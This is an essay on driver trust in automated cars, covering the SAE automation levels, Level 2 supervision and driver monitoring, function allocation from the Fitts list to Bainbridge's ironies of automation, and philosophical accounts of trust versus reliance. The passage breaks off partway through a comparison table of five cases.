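# Driver trust in self-driving cars and what delegation to an automated vehicle requires

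## What automated cars do and what they ask of the driver

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the work of driving for long stretches. Many new cars can stay in their lane and adjust their speed to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver's feet are off the pedals. Some can follow a navigation route through city traffic. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't have to supervise the car, but in almost all cars on sale to private buyers, including Teslas with the software the company calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout and correct the car when it makes a mistake.

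A driver who switches on an automated driving system hands over some of the driving. Researchers disagree about whether to describe this as dividing functions between person and machine, using a tool, or trusting the car. The answer depends largely on how much of the driving the car does and what remains for the person, and both vary more than the phrase "self-driving car" suggests.

### The driving task and the six levels

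The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers and other technical experts. The taxonomy divides the driving task into steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination and deciding when to travel fall outside the task, so even a passenger in a driverless taxi still makes those decisions.

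A system counts as driving automation only if it continuously steers or controls speed and adjusts to events on the road. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed regardless of traffic.

Most levels of driving automation differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning whoever acts when the system fails or reaches its operating limits. Those limits are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for.

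| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
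| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operating limits. A Level 4 system works within some boundary, such as a city district, while a Level 5 system would work wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive.

The levels describe the roles the manufacturer intended, regardless of how people actually behave. Someone who ignores the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the fallback. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a car's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on how it designed the system. Two cars can therefore behave alike on a motorway for an hour even though their makers have given the people inside quite different instructions.

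### A Level 2 system on the motorway

When a driver joins a motorway in a car with partial automation, the driver steers down the slip road by hand. Once the cameras have found the lane markings, a symbol on the dashboard typically shows that the system is available. The driver switches it on with a button or stalk and chooses a speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead. Cameras and other sensors then locate the lane and nearby traffic many times a second, and a computer uses the measurements to make small adjustments to the steering, motor and brakes. The car keeps to the middle of its lane, slows behind a lorry and speeds up again when the way is clear.

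Newer versions do much more. Mercedes-Benz's MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO also changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The driver starts it with a button on the steering wheel while the navigation is running. The system uses ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors.

The driver now has little steering to do but must supervise the car, which means watching as much as before and being ready to correct it. A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on a road and may give no alert when it misses one, so a driver can conclude nothing from the absence of a warning. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver sees that the car is failing to keep its distance in a curve and brakes without having received a warning.

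The driver also has to judge where to use the system. SAE International's definitions require Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not Level 2 systems, to enforce their own operating limits. A Level 2 system that its maker intended for motorways may well switch on elsewhere.

The driver switches the system off by pressing the button or the brake pedal, and it has to disengage at once. A fault can also shut it off. For example, if a camera fails and the car can no longer find the lane markings, the steering function shows a message and shuts down, and the driver must steer immediately.

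*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, shows that turning the wheel has different effects in different makes. In IIHS's tests, Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car in the lane when the driver made a gentle correction. The Tesla driver then had to switch the function on again, while the GM system could resume by itself after a lag. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on and let the driver shift the car within the lane.

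IIHS also surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used these four systems. Most believed theirs stayed on during such a correction, whether or not it did. The researchers then showed them a video of a car overtaking a pickup truck whose trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. Compared with the other owners, those with the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely to expect to stay hands-off in that situation. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so the rule about hands does not obviously explain the gap. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that having to reactivate a system repeatedly makes drivers less willing to intervene. However, the owners were reporting their intentions in an online survey, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

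Manufacturers use two main methods to check that the driver is supervising, and some cars combine them. One is a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands resting on the wheel move it slightly. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car displays a reminder, which the driver can clear with a small tug on the wheel. Because the sensor measures only force, a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone passes the check, and one who is looking ahead with a very light grip may fail it.

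A camera in the cabin measures the driver's attention more directly than a check for hands on the wheel. It detects which way the driver's head is turned and, in many cars, where the eyes point and whether they are open, using infrared light at night. If the driver's face or eyes are turned away from the road for longer than a set time, the car gives a warning. This makes hands-free Level 2 driving practical, because the system no longer has to rely on hand contact as evidence of attention. The camera still cannot establish that a driver who is looking at the road has taken in what is there.

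With either method, the warnings usually escalate from a message to a sound, and some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising. Even so, two earlier IIHS studies found that drivers do not always pay attention.

### A supervisor, a reader and a passenger

Imagine a stretch of roadworks where the lane markings disappear, and three people approaching it in different cars.

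The first driver is supervising a Level 2 car. Her hands may be off the wheel if the system allows it, but she has to see the cones, judge whether the car will follow them, and take over before it makes a mistake. A takeover is the moment when the driver resumes control. She has to decide when to do this herself, because if she waits for the car to prompt her, she may act too late.

The second is reading in a Level 3 car. BMW sold such a system, the Personal Pilot L3, until 2026. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers could do other things on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. To allow this, the car carried more equipment than most Level 2 cars do. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* mentions a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a live high-definition map.

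At the roadworks, the system itself has to recognise the problem. It may bridge a short gap in the markings by using its map or following the car in front. If the gap continues, it issues a request to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver puts the book down. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite research from 2015 in which eight to ten seconds were enough for a comfortable takeover. In that time a car covers about 130 to 170 metres at 60 km/h and 290 to 360 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed the system would have to foresee the need for a human from much further away.

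A driver who is reading while a Level 3 car drives itself does not have to supervise it, but must be ready to respond. SAE International calls this state receptivity and compares it to the way people can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. The driver must stay awake and within reach of the controls, and must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the car makes no request to take over. If the driver does not respond, some Level 3 cars will stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights.

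The third person is sitting in a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On launch day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards, including whether it had treated some as inapplicable.

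In SAE International's example of a Level 4 car at unexpected construction, a remote worker supplies a new path and the car drives it, while the passenger does nothing. A Cybercab passenger does have a stop button. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) explains that pressing it makes the car pull over when safe and connects the passenger with Tesla's support staff. The passenger can therefore ask for a stop, but the system determines where and when the car can safely make it. Not everyone wants this full hand-over. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey from February in which seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car.

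### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Driverless taxis are a service for riders. Someone who wants to own an automated car at the end of 2026 will find Level 2 systems that are widening in scope and hardly any Level 3 systems. One example of this trend is Mercedes-Benz's newest software, which Bierenkoven saw demonstrated in San Francisco and describes in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The car follows a route from one address to another while the driver keeps watch. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) compares the system to Tesla's. BMW also has a Level 2 system, whose certification allows it to be offered in 60 countries.

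| Level 2 system | What the driver must do | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Supervise throughout | In use in the US; not approved in most EU countries as of September 2026 | ABC News |
| Mercedes-Benz Hands-free Assist | Be ready to take over at any time; hands may leave the wheel on motorways, up to 130 km/h | Germany at the end of 2026, US during 2027 | Ashby |
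| Mercedes-Benz MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO | Watch the road over the whole route, city streets included | Already in China; selected Californian owners from December 2026; wider US and German launch in 2027 | Ashby, Bierenkoven |
| Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise | Watch the road; hands may leave the wheel under certain conditions | In American owners' cars by 2024 | IIHS |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Watch the road with hands on the wheel; a newer version allows hands-free driving | In American owners' cars by 2024 | IIHS |

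Level 3 systems have been short-lived in Europe and America. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked on motorways at up to 95 km/h in Germany. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, reported its withdrawal in January 2026. Soon afterwards, BMW dropped its own system, for which it had charged 6,000 euros, from the revised 7 Series. S&P Global (2026) blames limited usefulness and frequent deactivation, and cites BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, as saying that demand was too low for a profit. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz is still developing a later Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

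China's government has approved two Level 3 models, with speed limits of 50 and 80 km/h on specified roads, but only designated companies may operate them and they are not for sale to individuals. These details deserve some caution because they come from a machine-made summary of social media posts, AI透视镜's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026). BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, is still testing and has a permit for Level 3 trials at up to 120 km/h. One of its executives has said that sales could begin in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026) reports that Guangdong is urging carmakers to apply for approval and road trials.

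Buyers have been offered two kinds of car: one that let them take their attention off driving on a few roads at modest speeds, and one that drives nearly everywhere but needs their constant attention. Carmakers have settled on the second kind for now. Level 2 cars do a growing share of the driving, but the driver's duty to supervise them has not changed.

### The word "self-driving"

The everyday term "self-driving car" leaves unclear what the person inside is supposed to do. SAE International advises against the term because people use it in three ways: for a car with no driver present, for a car in which nobody is performing the driving task, and for a car in which a system performs any part of that task. The third use would include a car with adaptive cruise control.

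The ABC News report on the Cybercab launch uses "self-driving" in two senses that are easy to mix up. It calls the Cybercab "self-driving", and a few paragraphs later it refers to the software in Tesla owners' cars as "partial self-driving software". A Cybercab passenger has no means of driving, while an owner using the software has to supervise the car the whole time. In the product name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), only the bracketed word indicates that obligation.

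Advertising has blurred the levels as well. Mercedes-Benz uses the term "Level 2++", and Chinese carmakers have used "L2.5" and "L2.9", although SAE International rules out fractions because they obscure who is responsible for what. "L2.9" sounds close to Level 3, but the driver still has all the duties of Level 2. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) expects a compulsory national standard, GB 47955, to end such claims in China. Confusion about the levels has affected how people drive. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3, and whose attention lapsed.

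## Function allocation: dividing driving between person and machine

The SAE levels sort cars by who steers, who watches the road and who acts when the system fails. Engineers call deciding on such a division function allocation. They list the functions that the person and machine must cover between them, then assign each one to the person, the machine or some combination of the two. Designers first did this in settings such as factory floors and air traffic control, and *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) applies it to cars. Described this way, handing over the driving doesn't require trust. The driver gives some functions to the car and keeps the rest, and if each can perform its share, the journey should go well.

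### The list of 1951

In 1950 ten American psychologists began studying, for the US Air Navigation Development Board, what people and machines should each do in a future air traffic control system. Paul Fitts edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which contains eleven short statements that later writers named the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

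| People did better in 1951 at | Machines did better in 1951 at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
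| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some of this was based on measurements. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they saw their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists admitted that other parts were little better than informed opinion, and added that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do.

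A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to the operator. Many designers have worked more or less this way. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation.

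### Scales instead of columns

A two-column list has no place for a function that person and machine share, so later researchers drew up scales. Banks, Shaw and Large note in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that the oldest and most cited is the one Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. It has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. In between, the computer may suggest an action, wait for approval, or go ahead unless the person objects. A car that proposes to overtake and waits for the driver to tap the indicator is lower on this scale than one that overtakes unless the driver cancels.

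In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A blind-spot warning light automates the first two and leaves the decision and the steering to the driver. A Level 2 system automates part of all four, but the driver still has to acquire and analyse information herself, in parallel with the car, for the whole journey.

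Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, think such scales do more harm than good. They argue that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more automated, and that a real mission consists of many functions running at once, each divided differently between person and computer. They cite a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Department of Defense to stop debating levels. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a related complaint, that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the SAE levels, because they assign roles and aren't meant to measure how independent a car is. But they describe each role in only a few words, which may leave out details that matter for safety.

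### Motorway driving, item by item

Models of driving usually distinguish strategic tasks such as planning a route, tactical tasks such as overtaking, and moment-to-moment physical control of the car. The table compares the allocation of five motorway driving functions under the Fitts list with their allocation in a Level 2 system.

| Function | Kind of task | Better suited, by the Fitts list | With a Level 2 system on |
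|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Strategic | Machine for the calculation, person for the judgement | Driver, usually with navigation |
| Deciding when to overtake | Tactical | Person (judgement) | Driver, or the car in newer systems |
| Noticing and avoiding obstacles | Tactical | Person (patterns, improvising) | Car for some objects, driver for the rest |
| Keeping to the lane | Physical control | Machine (routine, precision) | Car |
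| Keeping speed and distance | Physical control | Machine (routine, quick response) | Car |

The two right-hand columns agree fairly well, and every function has a person or machine to perform it. But a Level 2 car also needs someone to watch how it keeps its lane and distance, and to correct mistakes before they cause a crash. The table has no row for this supervision because the job didn't exist until the designer divided up the others.

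Merat and Louw accept that driving by hand involves monitoring at every level, but they distinguish it from monitoring an automated system, because a driver who is steering has a physical link to what she monitors. When a lorry ahead slows down, a driver in manual control brakes when she thinks it is time to, whereas a driver supervising automation has to judge both when braking is due and whether the car is about to do it. She needs to know how late this car normally brakes and how late is too late. Waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up the time she would need to intervene.

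Fitts and his co-authors had considered a job of this kind and advised against it. People with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, they wrote, and someone who has not been following the traffic can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency. They proposed that machines instead monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. Railways already worked this way, with staff keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Automatic emergency braking applies the same principle to cars. A Level 2 car with a cabin camera combines both arrangements, because the camera monitors the driver who is monitoring the car.

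### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why the supervisor's job is so hard, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

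Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After spending long enough only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

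Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also can't check each of the automation's decisions, because it was installed to do the job better than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

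Only some of this applies to cars. A driver can see the car drifting towards the crash barrier without following the software's calculations, and the view through a windscreen changes far more than a dial on a control panel. The loss of skill and of an up-to-date picture of the situation seems to apply better. Banks and colleagues cite research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from partial automation, and this unsteady steering resembles the novice's overshooting.

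Lack of time is the greater difficulty. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown workable when a process can run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process. A car steering towards a barrier is one of these fast failures, but at Level 2 the driver has to correct it.

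She also doubted some of the usual remedies. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drivers can likewise tug the steering wheel to clear a reminder without paying attention to the road. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, which would be easier to do in a car because the driver can leave the system off for part of a journey. This would preserve the driver's skill, but it wouldn't help them stay attentive once the system was on again.

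### The substitution objection and interdependence

Bainbridge still thought that better displays, alarms and training could ease the operator's position. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the question of whether a person or a machine should perform each function. A designer who allocates functions by list compares the two and picks the better one. This makes sense only if the function and the work around it stay the same whoever performs it, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the designer is comparing person and machine at a job that will change when the machine arrives. They want designers to ask instead how people and automation can get along together.

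The owner survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety may contain an example. It found that owners of the four systems it covered differed in how ready they said they were to put their hands on the wheel. A table of functions would give no reason to expect this difference, because the car does the lane keeping in all four systems.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the remaining work changes because automating part of a task creates new interdependence, in which each side needs things from the other that it didn't need before. Woods is one of them, so this is more a development of the first objection than a second, independent one. A driver who steers by hand decides where the car will go next, so she doesn't need to be told. Once the car steers, she has to be able to see what it has detected, predict what it will do, and redirect it if necessary. Woods calls machinery that gives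 its operators too little of this information "strong silent automation". A dashboard picture of the surrounding vehicles helps, but it shows that the car has missed something only if the driver notices a gap in the picture while she is also watching the road.

The same article distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: how much a machine can do without help, and how freely people let it act. Problems arise when people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A Level 2 system that switches on outside its operating limits is an example, even though an allocation table would list the same division of tasks there as on the motorway.

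Because driver and car are interdependent, designers also have to choose how to link the two physically. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether driver and car should act on the controls together or take turns. Ford's and Nissan's systems are closer to acting together, while Tesla's Autopilot is closer to taking turns.

### A defence of the list

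De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory about which functions designers automate, rather than as a design procedure. They conclude that it meets six criteria from cognitive science: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation is reasonable, its parts are understandable, it is simple, it fits observations, and it extends to new cases. The list leaves out motivation, training, cost and much else, but they think it captures the main regularity, that people automate a function if a machine does it better and otherwise do not.

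They reply to Dekker and Woods that a call for good teamwork doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function, and that such theories are hard to prove wrong. They also point out that the 1951 report already described fading skill and the difficulty of taking over from a failed machine. They are right about this, and some critics have attacked the list without considering the chapter it appears in.

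The case for the list as a theory is weaker than the six satisfied criteria suggest. If designers use the list more than any other method, it is not very surprising that their designs agree with it. De Winter and Dodou concede that machines have overtaken people on some of the eleven points, and they note that in 1962 Fitts called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Cars that stop at traffic lights and turn at junctions now perceive the kind of patterns that the list reserved for people. The general rule of giving work to whichever side does it better can survive any such change, but only because it no longer depends on what the list contained.

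The defence also doesn't answer Bainbridge's main point. A theory may correctly predict that designers will give lane keeping to the car and leave emergencies to the driver, without showing that the driver can cope with those emergencies. Merat and Louw describe current car automation as a "leftover" approach, in which people get the tasks that machines can't yet do. Following Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report, they add that specialists in their field have to make sure people can manage those tasks.

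### When the division changes on the way

The Fitts list assigns each function permanently, but in a car the division can change several times in an hour. Researchers call this changing division dynamic function allocation. Merat and Louw imagine a car that can drive at Level 4 in a few areas, at Level 3 in some and at Level 2 in most. When it passes from a Level 4 area into a Level 2 area, the person inside has to notice the change and start supervising. If it enters an area where the system can't drive at all, she has to steer, control the speed and look out for obstacles from one moment to the next. A software update can also change the division overnight, so that the driver's idea of what her car does is out of date.

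If the division of driving can change, designers must decide who has the authority to change it. Merat and Louw suggest giving people less authority to take back control after the system has driven for a long time, because their attention and their grasp of the situation will probably have declined. This might suit a Level 4 car, which can keep driving without them. It would be dangerous at Level 2, where the driver is there to catch what the system misses and so must be able to overrule it immediately.

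The system can also return a function to the driver without warning. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment from their own research in which the automation failed without warning on two drives. On one drive, people read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes on it. On the other, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. With this extra task, they strayed out of their lane more often after the failure and took longer to regain control. Because neither drive included a warning, the comparison measures the effect of looking away from the road. Merat and Louw present the result as an illustration of the harm that unclear responsibilities do, but isolating that effect would have required a drive on which the car announced the change.

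### What an allocation table can settle

An allocation table helps identify functions that nobody performs, such as supervision on the motorway. It also gives the manufacturer a basis for clear instructions. When something goes wrong, investigators can use the table to determine whether the driver or the machine made the error, which Merat and Louw regard as one of the main reasons for allocating responsibility clearly.

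Function allocation doesn't cover what the driver comes to expect. Suppose her car has braked for the queue at the same exit every weekday for a month. She will expect it to brake tomorrow, and may look up a little later than she did in the first week, even though the allocation hasn't changed since she bought the car.

An entry such as "lane keeping: car" records what the designers built the system to do. It is not a promise that the system will do it, and at Level 2 the manufacturer tells the driver to be ready in case it doesn't. Between two colleagues, the same entry would normally mean that one has agreed to do the work and the other can stop thinking about it, but a driver who reads it that way has misunderstood the car.

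The entry "fallback: driver" in an allocation table shows who must take the task back, but not whether or how quickly the driver can do so. Banks and colleagues report that drivers of partially automated cars have taken from 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond in an emergency. At 130 km/h, the quickest would have travelled about 43 metres before responding, and the slowest about 540.

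## Reliance and trust: whether a car can be trusted at all

A driver whose car has braked for the same queue all month may well say that she trusts it. Many philosophers would say that she only relies on it, because only people, or things much like people, can be trusted. The distinction affects how closely she should watch the car. On several accounts, people who trust stop checking, but a driver in a Level 2 car has to check all the time.

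The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's view that someone who relies on an event plans on the supposition that it will happen. She may do so despite real doubts. A driver who keeps her foot off the brake because she supposes the car will slow down is relying on it, however nervous she feels. Most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what is added.

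### Goodwill and the test of betrayal

The modern debate goes back to Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, which recalls that Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but can't betray her, whereas a friend who promised to wake her and didn't bother could. Ever since Baier's paper, the test of trust has been whether the one relied on could betray, or at least let down, the person relying on them.

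Baier explains the test by saying that a person who trusts depends on another's goodwill towards her. The person who trusts accepts that the other could harm her but doesn't expect it. Kant's neighbours depended only on his habit, which he would have kept whatever he thought of them. Trust also leaves the other person some discretion. A postman may work out for himself where to take a letter when the family has moved, but a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond the discretion the parents gave her.

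Onora O'Neill objects that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Holton gives the opposite counterexample of a confidence trickster who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. O'Neill's objection is more damaging for road travel, because a passenger who gets into a taxi knows nothing about the driver's feelings. A defender of the goodwill account can reply that minimal goodwill is enough, but the term explains less as it is broadened to include ordinary decency and professional pride.

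A car bears nobody goodwill or ill will, so on this account a driver can only rely on it. She may still trust the company that made it, since Baier counts firms among the persons we can trust. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) denied that dependable performance amounts to trustworthiness. Her example is a mother who reliably attacks anyone who endangers her child. The child can count on her as he could on a well-programmed robot, but a trustworthy person also uses judgement about what is good for the person who trusts her. Some newer Level 2 systems choose when to change lanes, which looks like discretion, but they do so without any concern for what is good for the person inside.

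### Things with wills

Karen Jones argued in 1996, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that we can trust only things with wills, since only they can have goodwill, and that we can merely rely on machinery. By her definition, someone who trusts is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and about their competence in the matter at hand, and expects that the thought of being counted on will move them to act.

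The third part explains why trust can be unwelcome. People rarely mind when an acquaintance thinks well of them, but they may mind a good deal when she starts counting on them. The third part also shows why a driver can't make a car more reliable by trusting it. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car while half expecting him to abuse their trust, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It can work because the teenager notices that he is being trusted, which a lane-keeping system does not.

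Jones allowed that we can trust "agents, natural or artificial". The artificial agents she had in mind were probably the firms and government bodies she had just mentioned, though a reader today may take the phrase to include software. Even if a car did count as an artificial agent, it would still have to treat the driver's dependence as a reason to perform. The nearest thing in a Level 2 car is driver monitoring, but it discourages dependence by warning the driver when she seems to be leaving too much to the car.

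Strangers are the hardest case for Jones's view that trust involves goodwill. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, cites Margaret Urban Walker's point that we trust people on the pavement to leave us room to walk, although they have formed no attitude towards us. Jones came to think that a narrow notion of goodwill leaves out too many cases and that a broad one is a "meaningless catchall". She gave up the goodwill requirement and now describes trustworthy people as those who treat the fact that others count on them as a reason to act. This account doesn't require friendly feeling, but a car still doesn't qualify as trustworthy under it.

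### Reliance on a commitment

On Katherine Hawley's account, which Kelsall sets out before revising it, trusting someone with a task means believing that they are committed to doing it and relying on them to honour that commitment. Distrusting them means believing that they are committed but not relying on them to do it. The account does not require the person to have any particular motive.

If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat what is left over, you rely on her, but you have no complaint if she brings less one day. If the two of you regularly eat together and she has told you what she is bringing tomorrow, you can fairly feel betrayed if she brings less and you go hungry. The food and her feelings about you may be the same in both cases, and the only difference is her commitment. A commitment needn't be a formal promise. Someone who answers when you ask whether there is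 beer in the fridge implicitly commits to answering honestly. The account therefore covers the doctor and the taxi driver, who take on a commitment when they take on the job.

The definition of trust as relying on someone to keep a commitment you believe they have doesn't seem to fit small children. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes how his toddler eats whatever Nguyen hands him. This looks like a very pure form of trust, yet the child seems too young to believe that his father has a commitment. Kelsall disputes the other half of the definition, that trust requires reliance. In Kelsall's example, Sarah thinks Tom and Anna equally suitable to look after her cat, but asks Tom because he lives on her street. She doesn't rely on Anna, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't trust her. Kelsall therefore takes trust to be a belief about what someone would do if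 you relied on them to keep a commitment.

On Hawley's account, trust and distrust both require a commitment. A car makes no commitments, so a driver can neither trust nor distrust it, even if she refuses to switch on the lane keeping. Her attitude is the one we all have towards people who owe us nothing. The manufacturer can make commitments, but at Level 2 it tells the driver to be ready for the lane keeping to fail, so there is little she can hold the manufacturer to.

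### Ropes, the ground and steering

Nguyen thinks that all these philosophers have described one kind of trust and overlooked another. In the overlooked kind, trusting something to do a job is an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do the job with a disposition to dismiss questions about that acceptance. Neither requires the trusted thing to have a mind. Nguyen trusts the ground when he walks on a pavement thinking about other things. When he crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, he still relies on the ground to hold his weight, but he doesn't trust it, because he looks before each step.

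Climbing shows the difference between reliance and trust. A beginner may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still worry about hers halfway up a wall, even though she already relies on it completely for her life. In one training method, she jumps off just above her last anchor point again and again until falling bores her, then climbs a little higher and repeats. Eventually she stops thinking about the rope and can attend to the climb.

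The purpose of this kind of trust is to save attention. People can't check everything, so they rely on some things without checking them, as they do with their own memory or hands. Nguyen believes this also explains why some failures feel like betrayal. A collapsing bookshelf annoys him, but he would react much more sharply if his car's steering suddenly failed, because he has made the steering part of how he acts.

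Kelsall finds it absurd to say that a car has betrayed someone. He imagines a man accusing his broken-down car of betrayal. The man could reasonably be frustrated with the car, but he could feel betrayed only by a salesman who had deceived him about it. Nguyen disagrees less than he seems to, since he doesn't think that objects deserve moral criticism. He means something closer to alienation, the feeling of someone who can no longer control her hand. For driving, whether to call that feeling "betrayal" matters less than the change in attention that comes before it. Drivers can certainly stop thinking about whether a car will steer.

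Kearns raises a harder objection with the example of a despot's aide. The ruler announces that he will invade a neighbouring country, and the aide, who is terrified of him, accepts this at once and suppresses every doubt. Under the short definition, the aide trusts the ruler to invade, although he dreads the invasion. Kearns proposes adding that the trusted action must serve one of the truster's own ends. The short definition needs this addition, but Nguyen's fuller description already comes close to it, because it involves relying on a thing while putting its reliability out of mind, and the aide isn't relying on the invasion for anything. A driver on her way to work counts as trusting her car with or without the addition, since she wants the car to stay in its lane.

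### Five cases

The table applies the four accounts to things people depend on, four of them on the road.

| Case | Goodwill (Baier) | A will that responds (Jones) | Commitment (Hawley) | Not questioning (Nguyen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only | Trust, once the driver stops checking the speed |
| Taxi driver | Trust, if the passenger counts on more than fear of losing the licence | Trust, if the passenger expects the driver to care that she is counting on him | Trust, because he has agreed to take her there | Trust, once she stops watching how he drives |
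| Climbing rope | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only | Trust for the expert, reliance for the nervous beginner |
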